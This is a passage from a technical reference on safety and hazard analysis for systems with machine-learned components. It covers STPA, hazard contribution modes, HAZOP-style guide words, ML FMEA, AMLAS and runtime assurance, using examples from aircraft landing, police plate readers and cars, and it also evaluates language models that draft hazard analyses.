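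Nothing in the table depends on the controller being a neural network, so replacing a hand-written controller with a learned one changed little at this level. The first three hazards came from earlier analyses, including one of a flight test in which a controller built with traditional control theory performed the same kind of manoeuvre.

The constraints can also be exact. Let $\Delta_{\text{east}}$, $\Delta_{\text{north}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{up}}$ be the distances between the wingman and the lead aircraft in those three directions, and let $d$ be the minimum safe distance. The separation constraint is then

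$$\sqrt{\Delta_{\text{east}}^2 + \Delta_{\text{north}}^2 + \Delta_{\text{up}}^2} \ge d$$

Software can check this many times a second without any definition of what the network should do. But the check needs correct positions, and in a landing system the learned component estimates the position.

The analysis improved the design mainly by exposing missing connections. Hobbs and colleagues added signals between the crew, the network, the backup and the data recorder. They realised that the backup cannot prevent a collision if the test begins with the aircraft already too close, so they required a check of the starting position. After some debate, they placed the check at the crew's interface to warn the pilot before a new airspace boundary reaches the backup. They also wrote down a previously unstated assumption that the crew would change the boundary only while the safety pilot was flying.

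Hobbs and colleagues gave the network itself much less attention. Their tables list one cause of dangerous commands from the network, which is training that did not account for the safety constraints. They also list one requirement, which is to train the network with penalties for breaking limits, with the backup running, or both. For dangerous commands from the backup, whose formulas engineers wrote, the tables list nine causes, including a faulty position report, mismatched units and a badly specified boundary. Hobbs and colleagues describe the tables as work in progress, but the imbalance is what the pessimists would expect, because it is easier to list causes for software whose design an analyst can read.

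Have Leash is also an easier case than camera-based landing because the network receives positions as numbers and does not have to find anything in an image. The tables list sensor error as the cause of a wrong position, and the safety pilot is expected to notice it by looking out of the window. That is sensible for a test restricted to daylight and good visibility, but it would not help in fog, when someone might want a landing system.

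### A short STPA of a plate reader

The following analysis of a police plate reader is this reference's own illustration, not a published one. It begins with the event to be prevented, in which officers stop an innocent driver at gunpoint.

In STPA's terms this is a hazard, since the stop may end without injury. The possible losses are death or injury, and an innocent person's temporary loss of liberty. Aviation's usual definition of harm left open whether an hour held unhurt at the roadside counts. Under STPA it can count, because stakeholders may list anything they refuse to lose. The analysis must also include a second hazard, that a wanted vehicle passes the camera and police do not respond, because otherwise a plate reader that never gave an alert would be rated the safest.

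The control structure has three levels. Records staff add and remove hot-list entries. The plate reader compares each reading with the list and alerts an officer. The officer stops the car and decides whether to draw a weapon. Feedback comes from the photograph, the driver's documents and the dispatcher's answers. Drawing the diagram also leads the analyst to ask whether anyone reports the result of a stop to the records staff and the reader's supplier. If nobody does, the same false alert can happen again the next day.

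An alert may seem more like information than a command. Leveson and Thomas note that mistakes of this kind rarely affect the results, because the fourth step examines missing and incorrect feedback anyway. Treating the alert as a command gives these unsafe control actions:

| Kind | Unsafe control action | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The reader gives no alert when a wanted vehicle passes | A kidnapper drives on |
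| Given | The reader gives an alert when the vehicle is not wanted | Officers stop an innocent driver at gunpoint |
| Wrong time | The alert arrives several seconds after the wanted vehicle has passed | Officers stop the next car |
| Wrong duration | The alert stays on the screen after the dispatcher has cancelled it | A second patrol stops the car |

The late alert is a useful finding because the reading, the list entry and the match are all correct, so a test of the plate reader's accuracy would count it as a success.

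In the fourth step, analysts look for what might cause the plate reader to give an alert when the vehicle is not wanted, and for constraints that would keep each cause from leading to a stop.

| Cause | Constraint |
|---|---|
| The reader mistakes an 8 for a B | The officer must compare the photograph with the list entry before stopping the car |
| The characters match, but another state issued the plate | The screen must show both states, and the officer must confirm that they agree |
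| The owner has recovered a stolen car, but the entry remains | A dispatcher must confirm that the entry is still active |
| A clerk typed the wrong plate into the list | Records staff must check each new entry against the original report |

Of the causes in the table, only the misread character, and perhaps the wrong state, involves the learned component. The others would occur even with a perfect reader. The officer's unsafe control action, drawing a weapon on people whose vehicle is not wanted, leads to a further constraint that an unconfirmed alert must never be sufficient reason to draw a weapon. This constraint applies to every false alert, including those with causes missing from the table, and analysts can write it without studying the neural network.

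The analysis shows a trade-off between the two hazards. Raising the plate reader's confidence cut-off would prevent some false alerts but make it miss more wanted vehicles. Choosing the cut-off requires test data and a decision about how many missed vehicles to accept to prevent one wrongful stop. The analysis cannot show how often the plate reader confuses 8 with B, or whether an officer driving at night will compare the photograph with the entry.

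### Sepsis alerts, insulin pumps and image generators

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tested whether STPA needs major changes for machine learning by applying it to three very different models. One was a linear regression, under development in the Netherlands, that warns doctors when a premature baby may have sepsis. Another, in Canada, used reinforcement learning to set insulin doses for people with diabetes, with no human approving each dose. In the third case, artists used text-to-image models to make storyboards for videos. The researchers drew nine control diagrams across the three cases, covering development as well as use.

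Researchers found that STPA's concepts and steps applied to AI systems with a few adaptations, which they published as a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). Most of the changes are to the first step. The researchers extended the losses considered beyond physical harm to include things such as loss of patient privacy and harm to artists' creativity, and recommended published lists of algorithmic harms as a source of ideas. They also gave examples of where an analyst might draw the boundary of an AI system.

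They found problems that a test of the finished model could miss. For the sepsis alert, the team preparing the data could choose input variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of infection. A model trained on them might score well by detecting the suspicion instead of the disease. They also found missing feedback between the people who assemble a dataset and those who later train a model on it. The sepsis alert, like the plate reader, raises the question of whether it controls people or only informs them. The alert controls doctors only if a hospital requires them to act on it.

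Rismani and colleagues also found it hard to draw an STPA boundary around a model alone, because the boundary should contain things that someone can control. Developers choose a model's data and architecture, but they do not control what it learns.

The study shows that an analyst can carry out the steps, but not that the steps find the hazards that matter. The lead author conducted the three analyses, co-authors and subject experts checked them, and four people tried out a draft of the guideline. Rismani and colleagues did not compare the results with those of another method or with problems that later appeared in use.

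Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues at York take a similar position on safety work as a whole. In their SACE guidance, safety work for autonomy adds to existing safety processes rather than replacing them. An aircraft maker would therefore keep its established hazard analysis and add what a learned component requires.

### The model as a single box

How much system-level hazard analysis must add to cover learned components is in dispute. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. All 31 modelled the system in operation, but only two also modelled its development, and all of them showed the learned component as a single box. Qi and colleagues argue that this is adequate for conventional components, whose specifications and workings engineers understand. A learned component's errors can come from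 its data, training or architecture, and an analysis of operation alone will not find those causes. The formation-flight study similarly has only one line about training.

DeepSTPA keeps the steps of STPA and extends the control structure in two ways. It adds the stages of development, from preparing data to training, evaluation and deployment, and treats the developers as controllers who can take unsafe actions. It also divides the network into its layers.

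Qi and colleagues demonstrated DeepSTPA on a car's automatic emergency brake, controlled by a network trained through reinforcement learning. Ordinary STPA shows that the network might not give the correct braking signal. DeepSTPA adds that a developer might choose the wrong training settings or leave a secondary goal out of the *reward function*, the formula that scores the network's behaviour during training. It also adds that a layer inside the network might summarise its input too coarsely and lose information.

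Adding the developers is the more convincing of the two changes, because they make decisions at particular times and in particular contexts, and STPA was designed to analyse such decisions. For example, "The team releases a detector trained only on summer images for use in winter" is a valid unsafe control action, and the constraint against it could prevent a failure from dataset shift.

Dividing the network into layers helps less. A layer has no requirement of its own, so there is no standard for deciding when it is too coarse. Under the handbook's rules, a coarse layer is also a cause of an unsafe action, not an unsafe action itself. Qi and colleagues derive safety requirements that include using more varied training data and rewarding the network more often during training. This is sound general advice, but a team could follow all of it and still produce a braking system that fails to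 detect a pedestrian.

Qi and colleagues rated STPA and DeepSTPA themselves. They judged that STPA identified hazards "partially" and DeepSTPA "comprehensively", but they did not count the hazards. They also judged that DeepSTPA took more time and money. PHASE, published a year later, included data collection and training in its diagrams without dividing the model into layers. This suggests that analysts had left out the development stages mostly out of habit, not because STPA could not cover them.

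### Hazard analyses drafted by language models

Adding development stages lengthens an already laborious method. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a small system with 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe control actions (four per command) and 320 causal scenarios (four per unsafe action). Several groups have therefore tried using language models to write the first draft of the analysis.

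Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to analyse a simple app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups with an interest in the app and 145 possible losses. The model then produced 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars, and merging similar ones under human supervision reduced these to 50. One was that the app might recommend trails in dangerous conditions or ecologically sensitive areas, which Hong and colleagues say they would not have anticipated without a systematic analysis. Another, that the system lacks a central dashboard, describes a missing solution rather than a dangerous state, so it fails the test for a hazard in Leveson and Thomas's handbook. The list is also at least five times as long as they recommend.

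Raeisdanaei and colleagues leave the first two steps to engineers. The model then drafts unsafe actions and scenarios from the control diagram, and an engineer discards those that do not fit the system. They cite two earlier evaluations in which about half or fewer of such outputs were correct.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, tried to prevent omissions with ordinary code. Their tool creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and kind of unsafe action, and the language model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. They tested five models on a car's emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing controller. The average number of unsafe actions per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. These counts do not measure correctness, and newer models may behave differently,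 but the spread still shows a weakness. The tool can guarantee that the model considers all four kinds of unsafe action for each command in the diagram, but it cannot guarantee that the diagram includes every command, because the model also proposes the diagram.

Tetteh and colleagues also describe typical errors, such as citing safety standards that do not exist and writing constraints too vague to test. They gave the model 21 rules against these errors and tested it on 20 requests designed to provoke them. The average score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2.

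The largest test, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used a different kind of analysis. Under ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard that Salay and Czarnecki examined, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, how often the situation arises and how easily people can avoid the harm. A fixed table converts the three ratings into an integrity level from A to D, or into "QM", which calls for no special safety measures. *SAFARI* collected 3,000 such analyses from industrial projects, all about cars that produce drive force unexpectedly, and tested nine language models on 1,000 of them.

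The models rated risk poorly. The best score for the integrity level was 0.261 on a scale where 1 is perfect and rare levels count as much as common ones. The best plain accuracy was 53%. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The engineers rated the situation easy to control and assigned level B, while a model rated it very hard to control and assigned level D. A few simple fixed rules rated controllability better than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

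Asking the models to write out their reasoning made the more dangerous mistake more common. With written reasoning, they assigned QM to 41% of the events that engineers had placed in levels A to C, compared with 15% without it. These results support Raeisdanaei and colleagues' doubt that language models could judge severity and controllability. STPA does not require such ratings, so this weakness matters more to car-makers who follow the standard than to analysts who use STPA.

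Wu and colleagues describe the models' written hazards as plausible, but their own scores are mixed. The models usually identified the right people at risk, yet none scored above 0.2 out of 1 for the chain of events leading to the hazard. In one example, the engineers described a car that accelerates on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model described a straight road and left out the distance, which it had been given. It may not have been given the slope, since the printed scenario doesn't mention one. Leaving out the distance would also matter in STPA, where whether a command is unsafe depends on its context.

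## The view that learned components need their own hazard categories

In an STPA, "the estimated height is greater than the true height" is one possible cause of a dangerous command. The engineers who train the detector also need to know how large an error the aircraft can tolerate, which errors matter most, and whether even a correct output could be dangerous. Some researchers therefore want hazard categories designed for learned components.

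Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, proposed four hazard categories, which they call *hazard contribution modes*. They accept the pessimists' point about missing specifications, so they sort a component's outputs by their effect on the wider system. Each mode is a category of output that can put that system in a hazardous state. Unlike a failure mode, it can include correct outputs, and it excludes failures that endanger no one. Smith and colleagues expect engineers to use the modes alongside failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA).

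### Accurate, acceptable and safe

Smith and colleagues measure an output's error as its distance from a reference value. For a detector trained on labelled images, the reference is the true answer. For a network trained by trial and error, it is the action that would earn the most reward. They compare the error with three limits. The *accuracy bounds* determine whether the output counts as accurate, the *requirement* determines whether the component has failed, and the *safety threshold* determines whether the output can make the system hazardous.

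Suppose a camera system estimates how far an aircraft is to the side of the runway's centreline. Its developers call an estimate accurate if it is within 1 metre of the truth, and the written requirement allows errors of up to 3 metres. The safety threshold depends on the rest of the aircraft. If the runway is 15 metres wide, its edge is 7.5 metres from the centreline. The aircraft's wheels are 1.5 metres out from its middle, and gusts and imperfect steering can push it up to 4 metres off course, which leaves 2 metres for errors in the estimate.

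| Error in the estimate | Accurate (within 1 m)? | Meets the requirement (within 3 m)? | Safe (within 2 m)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1.5 m | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2.5 m | No | Yes | No |
| 3.5 m | No | No | No |

An estimate that is off by 1.5 metres is inaccurate but safe. An error of 2.5 metres is more worrying, because the component meets its requirement but the aircraft may still run off the runway. In practice this would mean that the requirement was wrong, since it should be at least as strict as the safety threshold. Hand-written software can have the same fault.

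With these numbers, an accurate estimate is always safe. But in a strong crosswind, gusts and steering errors might use up 5.4 metres instead of 4, leaving 0.6 metres for error in the estimate. An estimate that was off by 0.8 metres would then be accurate but unsafe, even though the detector had not changed.

The direction of an error can matter too. Smith and colleagues' diagram shows an accurate output that is unsafe and a less accurate one that is safe, which is possible only if errors in one direction are more dangerous than errors in the other. Near the ground, for example, slightly overestimating the aircraft's height may be worse than greatly underestimating it.

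Smith and colleagues make the large assumption that someone can supply the safety threshold, and they leave the method of deriving it to others. The 2-metre threshold came from the width of the runway, the wheels, the wind and the steering, so testing the detector alone could not have produced it. A threshold is also easier to set for a distance than for a choice between "runway" and "taxiway", and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that such classifications may need more complicated boundaries.

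### The four modes

The other distinction is between expected and unexpected performance. Performance is *expected* if the component does at least as well in use as it did in validation, on the kinds of input that the system's requirements cover. It is *unexpected* if the component produces outputs or effects that nobody anticipated and that did not appear in validation. Combining this distinction with accuracy gives the four modes.

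Smith and colleagues illustrate the *expected and accurate* mode with a lane-keeping car. Road workers have removed the old lane markings, but traces remain. The network finds an old line and accurately measures the distance to it, and the car drifts into the next lane. Roadworks are a well-known hazard, but the developers left them out of the training data.

This example differs from the crosswind. The network's measurement is accurate if the reference is the old line, but badly wrong if the reference is the line the car should follow. A team that labelled only valid lanes would record an error. The mode therefore depends partly on how developers label their data.

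In the *expected with error* mode, the same car is on an ordinary road with good markings. Small errors from camera position, image processing and merging sensor data add up until the edge of the lane appears farther away than it is, and the car steers over it. The developers could have predicted these errors but did not check whether their total would exceed the safety threshold. An attacker could cause the same effect by tampering with the input.

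In the *unexpected and accurate* example, an unmanned aircraft has learned by trial and error to avoid collisions. Banking left often works, so training rewarded it. In uncontrolled airspace, a human-piloted aircraft suddenly appears head-on at close range. The rules of the air require both aircraft to turn right. If the pilot does so and the unmanned aircraft banks left, they both turn towards the same side and may collide.

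The left bank is "accurate" only in the sense that the reward formula scored it highest. More simply, the formula left out a rule that every pilot knows. A programmer who forgot the rule could have introduced the same fault in a hand-written controller.

In the *unexpected with error* example, a car's detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against an equally dark background in poor visibility, so the car does not brake. The detector had good average scores in validation, but the validation data did not include this rare combination.

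The table gives an invented plate-reader example of each mode, for illustration.

| Mode | Plate-reader illustration |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | The reader reads the characters correctly, but the wanted plate with those characters is from another state. The developers knew that states reuse characters. |
| Expected with error | The reader mistakes an 8 for a B about as often as it did in testing, and one misreading matches a wanted plate. |
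| Unexpected and accurate | The reader correctly reads the plate of a stolen car on the back of a recovery truck. The truck's driver is returning the car to its owner, but officers stop the truck at gunpoint. |
| Unexpected with error | A state issues plates with a small picture between the characters. The reader takes the picture for a zero, and the result matches a wanted plate. |

Better character recognition would help with only two of these. The modes therefore have a practical advantage over a single accuracy score, which would count the other two readings as successes.

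### Causes and mitigations

Smith and colleagues attribute the expected modes to gaps in development. Accurate outputs become dangerous when developers know about a hazardous condition, such as a faulty sensor, but leave it out of the training data or the loss (the number that training reduces). Errors become dangerous when developers sample the data badly, choose a loss that doesn't account for the safety threshold, or validate the component in too few conditions.

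Developers can prevent much of this by adding the known conditions to the training and test data, penalising dangerous outputs in the loss, and comparing errors with the safety threshold as well as the accuracy bounds. Smith and colleagues warn that more varied data can also make training harder, sometimes so much that it fails to converge.

Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, developed one version of the change to the loss. They calculate how much a given perception error would reduce the safety of the complete system, including its controller, and add a term for this risk:

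$$\text{loss} = \text{ordinary loss} + \lambda \times \text{risk}$$

λ sets the weight given to the risk. In a landing system, a sideways error of 2 metres could then be penalised more heavily just before touchdown than the same error 2 kilometres out. Corso and colleagues also generate extra training data for the situations where errors matter most. Both steps are remedies for a component, but they require analysing a model of the whole system.

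Smith and colleagues suggest two causes of the unexpected modes, dataset shift and insufficient validation. Both stem from developers' mistaken beliefs about the environment or about the system that contains the component. A fuller description of the operating domain, more representative data and broader validation should help, but developers cannot add a condition to the training data if none of them has thought of it. Smith and colleagues therefore rely more on detecting dangerous outputs during operation and recovering from them. Their suggestions include runtime monitors, a way to disconnect the component, and a second component of a different design whose disagreement with the first would reveal a problem.

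Detection is harder when the output is accurate, because there is no error to find. A second plate reader would read the plate on the recovery truck the same way as the first. A monitor could block the left bank, but only if somebody had programmed it with the rule about turning right, and a person who remembered the rule could also have put it in the reward formula. A monitor that checks the distance between the aircraft would be more general, but it might still act too late at close range.

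### The argument for a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Smith and colleagues designed a reusable template for each mode and published the one for expected and accurate outputs. The published template is a diagram that breaks each claim into narrower claims, down to the evidence that supports them.

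The main claim for the landing system would be that the developers have acceptably managed the danger from accurate position estimates with respect to one named hazard, such as the aircraft being too far to the side of the runway. Two lines of argument support this claim.

1. The first goes through the component's outputs. For each, the developers show either that it is not hazardous when accurate, or that the system will mask it when it crosses the safety threshold.
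2. The second goes through the known causes of the mode. For each, the developers show what they have done about it, for example that the training data include the conditions known to precede the hazard.

The team repeats the argument for each hazard the component could contribute to. Another template combines the four modes into a claim about the component's total contribution.

The first line depends on the system being able to detect when an output crosses the threshold, an assumption that Smith and colleagues write into the diagram. To detect a sideways error of 2 metres, the aircraft needs another source of position that is at least that accurate. If it uses the camera because of GPS jamming, it may not have one.

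The second line is only as complete as the list of causes. The modes cover every output, since an output is either accurate or not and either expected or not, but nothing guarantees that the lists of causes are complete. STPA has a similar limit, because its four kinds of unsafe command are complete but its contexts are not. Smith and colleagues describe their scheme as a guide to systematic thinking and say that neither the modes nor the causes are meant to be complete.

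One gap is errors that involve time. Each mode is defined by comparing a single output with a set of limits, so there is no obvious place for a position that was correct half a second ago or a runway that goes undetected in every third frame.

### Guide words for perception

Other component-level methods divide the problem differently. Suppose that during a landing, snow covers the runway, ploughs have cleared the parallel taxiway, and the detector marks the taxiway as the runway. Smith and colleagues would classify this as "expected with error" if the developers had planned for snow and "unexpected with error" if they had not.

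Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, adapted HAZOP, a method that prompts analysts with guide words. They look for a *hazardous internal system state*, in which the system's model of the world, or of itself, differs significantly from reality. Small differences don't count, because every such model is slightly late and imprecise. The decision-making software has nothing else to check the model against, so it can follow its rules correctly and still do something dangerous.

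Their ten guide words are mostly the classic ones with new meanings. They left out "before" and "after", which concern order, and added "intermittent" because real perception systems often find an object, lose it and find it again. In one of their examples, an aircraft system for detecting the centre lines of runways and taxiways also marked the joins in the concrete, an error they classify under "more".

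Seven of the guide words, applied here to the runway detector for illustration, give these deviations:

| Guide word | Deviation |
|---|---|
| Not | The detector finds no runway although one is in view |
| More | The detector marks joins in the concrete as runway edges |
| Part of | The detector misses the near end of the runway |
| Other than | The detector marks the taxiway as the runway |
| Reverse | The system reports an aircraft left of the centreline as right of it |
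| Late | The detector finds the runway too late to correct the approach |
| Intermittent | The detector finds the runway in some frames and not in others |

The guide word "other than" helps an analyst find the taxiway error without first thinking of snow. The analyst can then ask what the aircraft would do next and whether a runway map would reveal the mistake. "Reverse" is useful because software can often recognise the result as impossible. Molloy and McDermid mention a medical device that caused two deaths, partly because it did not respond to impossible values.

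The method is weaker on causes. Molloy and McDermid's tables for a lane-centring camera list "incorrect interpretation of camera data" among the causes of every deviation. That cause would also apply to the taxiway case, but the developers could not work out from it which images to collect.

Molloy and McDermid anticipate the objection that competent designers would find these problems anyway, and reply that such problems keep appearing in vehicles on the road. They also expect the lists to become reusable, as they have in civil aviation, where aircraft makers keep lists of known hazards for standard functions and extend them for new designs. The Airbus A380's steerable landing gear, for example, added the hazard of landing with the wheels pointing the wrong way. A shared list for runway detectors could grow in the same way, although each new entry might come from an accident.

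### Looking inside development

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) presents HILLS, a method that applies guide words to development as well as operation. Qi later worked on DeepSTPA, which uses a similar idea. HILLS has three levels: the whole system, the development of the learned component, and the inside of the network. Qi and colleagues call problems at the two lower levels *latent hazards*, because they can cause an accident only through the rest of the system.

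Their example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock. At the system level, they use the guide word "no" to identify the loss of the camera signal, which could send the vehicle on an erratic path, and they suggest acoustic guidance as a backup. At the development level, they use "wrong" to identify labelling mistakes. They add "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered and "incapable" for data that people cannot label.

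"Incapable" would be a good prompt for the snowy landing because it raises the question of what labellers do when they cannot see the corners of a runway. If they skip those images, the detector never learns from snow-covered runways, even if the team has collected hundreds of images of them.

The rest of HILLS is less convincing. Several labelling problems lead to the same latent hazard, "low prediction accuracy", which does not identify the errors that endanger the vehicle. At the lowest level, the advice includes using a deeper network and choosing a suitable learning rate, which developers would do anyway. Analysts connect the levels partly by looking for shared guide words, so "no localisation" at one level may be related to "no action" at another. Qi and colleagues admit that the choice of words is subjective, so the connection can disappear if two analysts describe the same problem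 differently.

Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), most of them at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, examine development in more detail in *Introducing The ML FMEA*. They divide it into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the deployed model, and list possible failures and remedies for each. In the first step, for example, a data request may arrive late or take too long, so that the model trains on data from the wrong season. The remedy is to specify the place, season, time of day and precipitation in the request. A team that used this list for a runway detector would have a good chance of noticing that it had no pictures of snow.

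The team then rates each failure for severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, and multiplies the three ratings. With invented ratings out of ten, missing winter images might score 9 × 4 × 3 = 108, while small inconsistencies in how people mark the corners might score 4 × 7 × 5 = 140. The team would then address the inconsistencies first, even though the missing images could lead an aircraft to land on a taxiway. A team should therefore also consider severity separately.

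Schmitt and colleagues say that machine-learning experts already know most of the remedies, but typically use them to fix a model that performs poorly. Their method applies these remedies in advance. A follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action* (2026), adds steps to the method and describes it as now proven in practice.

### From a hazard to a number

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, concentrates on what the developers must show. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, published the first version, and Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe it with a worked example. It has six stages:

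1. Define the component's role, its environment and the safety requirements that apply to it.
2. Turn these into requirements that developers can test on a trained model.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and record the reasons for each choice.
5. Verify the model on data that its developers have not used.
6. Check that it still meets its requirements on the real equipment, and monitor it in use.

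Each stage of AMLAS contributes evidence and a part of the safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied AMLAS to a system that brakes for pedestrians and reports that the process results in 34 pieces of evidence.

Paterson and colleagues use the example of a car that must recognise stop signs. They begin with how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful driver, and how many signs the car will meet. They combine these with the camera's frame rate and the car's stopping distance to reach three illustrative requirements. The detector must find a sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames.

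Developers do not usually measure detectors this way, so the next stage converts the requirements into a score of at least 0.90 for *mean average precision*, a standard measure that combines missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes. Since it measures how well boxes overlap in the image, the developers must also show that a model with this score places signs within 1.2 metres on the road. The model must reach this score in different levels of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, and for signs that are damaged or partly hidden.

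The 95% requirement has to apply to each sign separately. If a tester pools the frames from all signs, a detector that detects nineteen signs in every frame and never detects the twentieth could pass. A landing system's average could likewise look acceptable even if the detector always chose the taxiway at one airport.

For the snowy landing, AMLAS would require the developers to set a measurable limit, collect images for each relevant combination of conditions and test the extremes. But someone would still have to name the conditions. Snow is not on Paterson and colleagues' list, though snow on a sign would partly count as obscuration. AMLAS also takes the system's hazards as given, so if the earlier analysis did not include landing on a taxiway, AMLAS would not add it. Paterson and colleagues say that developers must combine AMLAS with guidance for the wider system, such as the SACE guidance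 from Hawkins and colleagues.

They report that defining the scope and requirements was also a significant challenge when other researchers applied AMLAS to a system that recommends sepsis treatments. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe. The paper lists precise safety measures for learned components among the open questions.

### Hazards that depend on other components

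Smith and colleagues leave interactions between components out of their analysis, although they note that a component's contribution often depends on them. Such interactions mattered in the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by an Uber self-driving test car as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Molloy and McDermid use the accident to illustrate "late", because the software identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact, and "intermittent", because it repeatedly changed its classification of her. Each time it reclassified her, the software also discarded its record of her movement. At one point, it predicted that she would continue along the left-turn lanes instead of across the road.

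A tracker that kept the record might have predicted her path despite the changing labels. A list of the detector's hazardous outputs would include the label changes, but an analyst could not judge how dangerous they were without knowing how the tracker handled them.

The same is true of the 2-metre threshold for the runway estimate. If engineers fit a steering system that holds the aircraft 1 metre closer to its intended path, the threshold rises to 3 metres, and an error of 2.5 metres no longer counts as hazardous. The modes therefore describe a component in a particular system, and a supplier cannot work them out once for every buyer of the detector.

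A later aviation example, in Denney and Pai's *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), considers a hazard of the combined system: a taxiing aircraft with a learned position estimator and a conventional controller moves too far from the centreline. Its many possible causes include the controller steering away when it should not, which concerns the conventional part of the system, and centreline markings that the camera cannot see, which concern the learned part. Either can lead to the aircraft leaving the runway.

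### The modes in hand-written software

Smith and colleagues say their modes apply to any software whose effects on the wider system are hard to specify in advance. They propose the modes for learned components because conventional software already has its own hazard analysis methods.

Examples from hand-written software are easy to find. The pitch controller with the faulty sensor and the Mars Polar Lander's software both produced outputs that were accurate by their own rules, and the lander's early engine shutdown was unexpected. These cases are evidence against the claim that learned components need their own hazard categories, at least for the effects of their outputs.

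The causes and remedies differ more. Developers can respond to the missed pedestrian with more night-time images, a different loss or a second sensor, but they cannot find and correct a faulty line of code. The lander's engineers could have added the missing requirement, and no amount of data could have replaced it. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues agree with the SACE guidance that existing safety processes need additions, and they see the need especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions.

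### Using "unexpected" in advance

"Unexpected" is a difficult category for an analyst to apply because it depends on what a team knew rather than on what the component did. Once Smith and colleagues had described the left bank, any developer who read their paper could plan for it. Two teams with identical detectors could put the taxiway error in different modes because only one of them had thought of snow.

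Before deployment, the category can be a placeholder for hazards that have not been identified. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) includes such an entry for self-driving cars: "Unseen object causes model failure". The paper rates the overall risk as high and recommends more varied training data and detection of unfamiliar inputs. Nobody can test for the objects one by one, because the entry does not identify them, but it can still justify adding a fallback.

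An analyst could also estimate how much is missing from a list of known errors. Suppose that testers have recorded 200 errors by a runway detector and sorted them into kinds, of which 12 have occurred only once. A standard statistical rule, the Good–Turing estimate, gives the chance that the next error will be of a new kind:

$$\frac{\text{kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{errors recorded}} = \frac{12}{200} = 6\%$$

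If the figure stays at 6% after months of testing, the list is far from complete. But the estimate assumes that the next error will come from the same conditions as the first 200, so it is least reliable under dataset shift, one of the two causes that Smith and colleagues suggest for unexpected outputs.

Some hazards become apparent only in use. Paterson and colleagues describe an application of AMLAS to a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Clinical use revealed hazardous conditions that the team had not identified during design. One was a "true positive classification but under-annotated tissue map", meaning that the system correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the tissue. An analyst would class this as unexpected and accurate when considering the classification, but as unexpected with error when considering the map. The discovery led the team to re-evaluate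 its original hazard analysis.

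## The view that the system around the component should limit it

Aircraft makers can't wait for accidents to reveal every hazard, so some engineers design the rest of the system to stop a wrong position estimate from bringing the aircraft too low, whatever caused the error. Durand and colleagues defend their cargo aircraft on these grounds, treating safety as a property of the whole system, not just of the runway detector.

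### Runtime assurance

*Runtime assurance* lets software that nobody has proved safe control a vehicle for as long as something simpler could still rescue it. The best-known design, the Simplex architecture, works in four steps:

1. An untrusted controller, such as a neural network, proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts where that command would take the aircraft.
3. A switch passes the command on if the predicted state is safe.
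4. If the predicted state is unsafe, the switch uses a command from a simple, trusted backup controller.

One example is Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its backup as a preset manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up. Engineers can concentrate on verifying the monitor, the switch and the backup, and leave the untrusted controller unverified.

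The switching rule in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) amounts to:

$$\text{command used} = \begin{cases} \text{proposed command} & \text{if the predicted next state is in the safe set} \\ \text{backup command} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The difficulty is in defining the safe set. Suppose an aircraft flies at 50 metres per second straight towards the edge of its permitted airspace, and the backup is a level turn at a 30-degree bank. The radius of the turn is

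$$r = \frac{v^2}{g \tan 30^\circ} = \frac{50^2}{9.81 \times 0.577} \approx 441 \text{ m}$$

Rolling into the turn takes 2 seconds, or another 100 metres. If the measured position can be wrong by 20 metres, the backup needs 441 + 100 + 20 = 561 metres. The monitor checks once a second whether the aircraft would still have that much room a second later.

| Distance to the boundary | Predicted distance after 1 second | Decision |
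|---|---|---|
| 700 m | 650 m | Pass the command |
| 650 m | 600 m | Pass the command |
| 600 m | 550 m | Switch to the backup |

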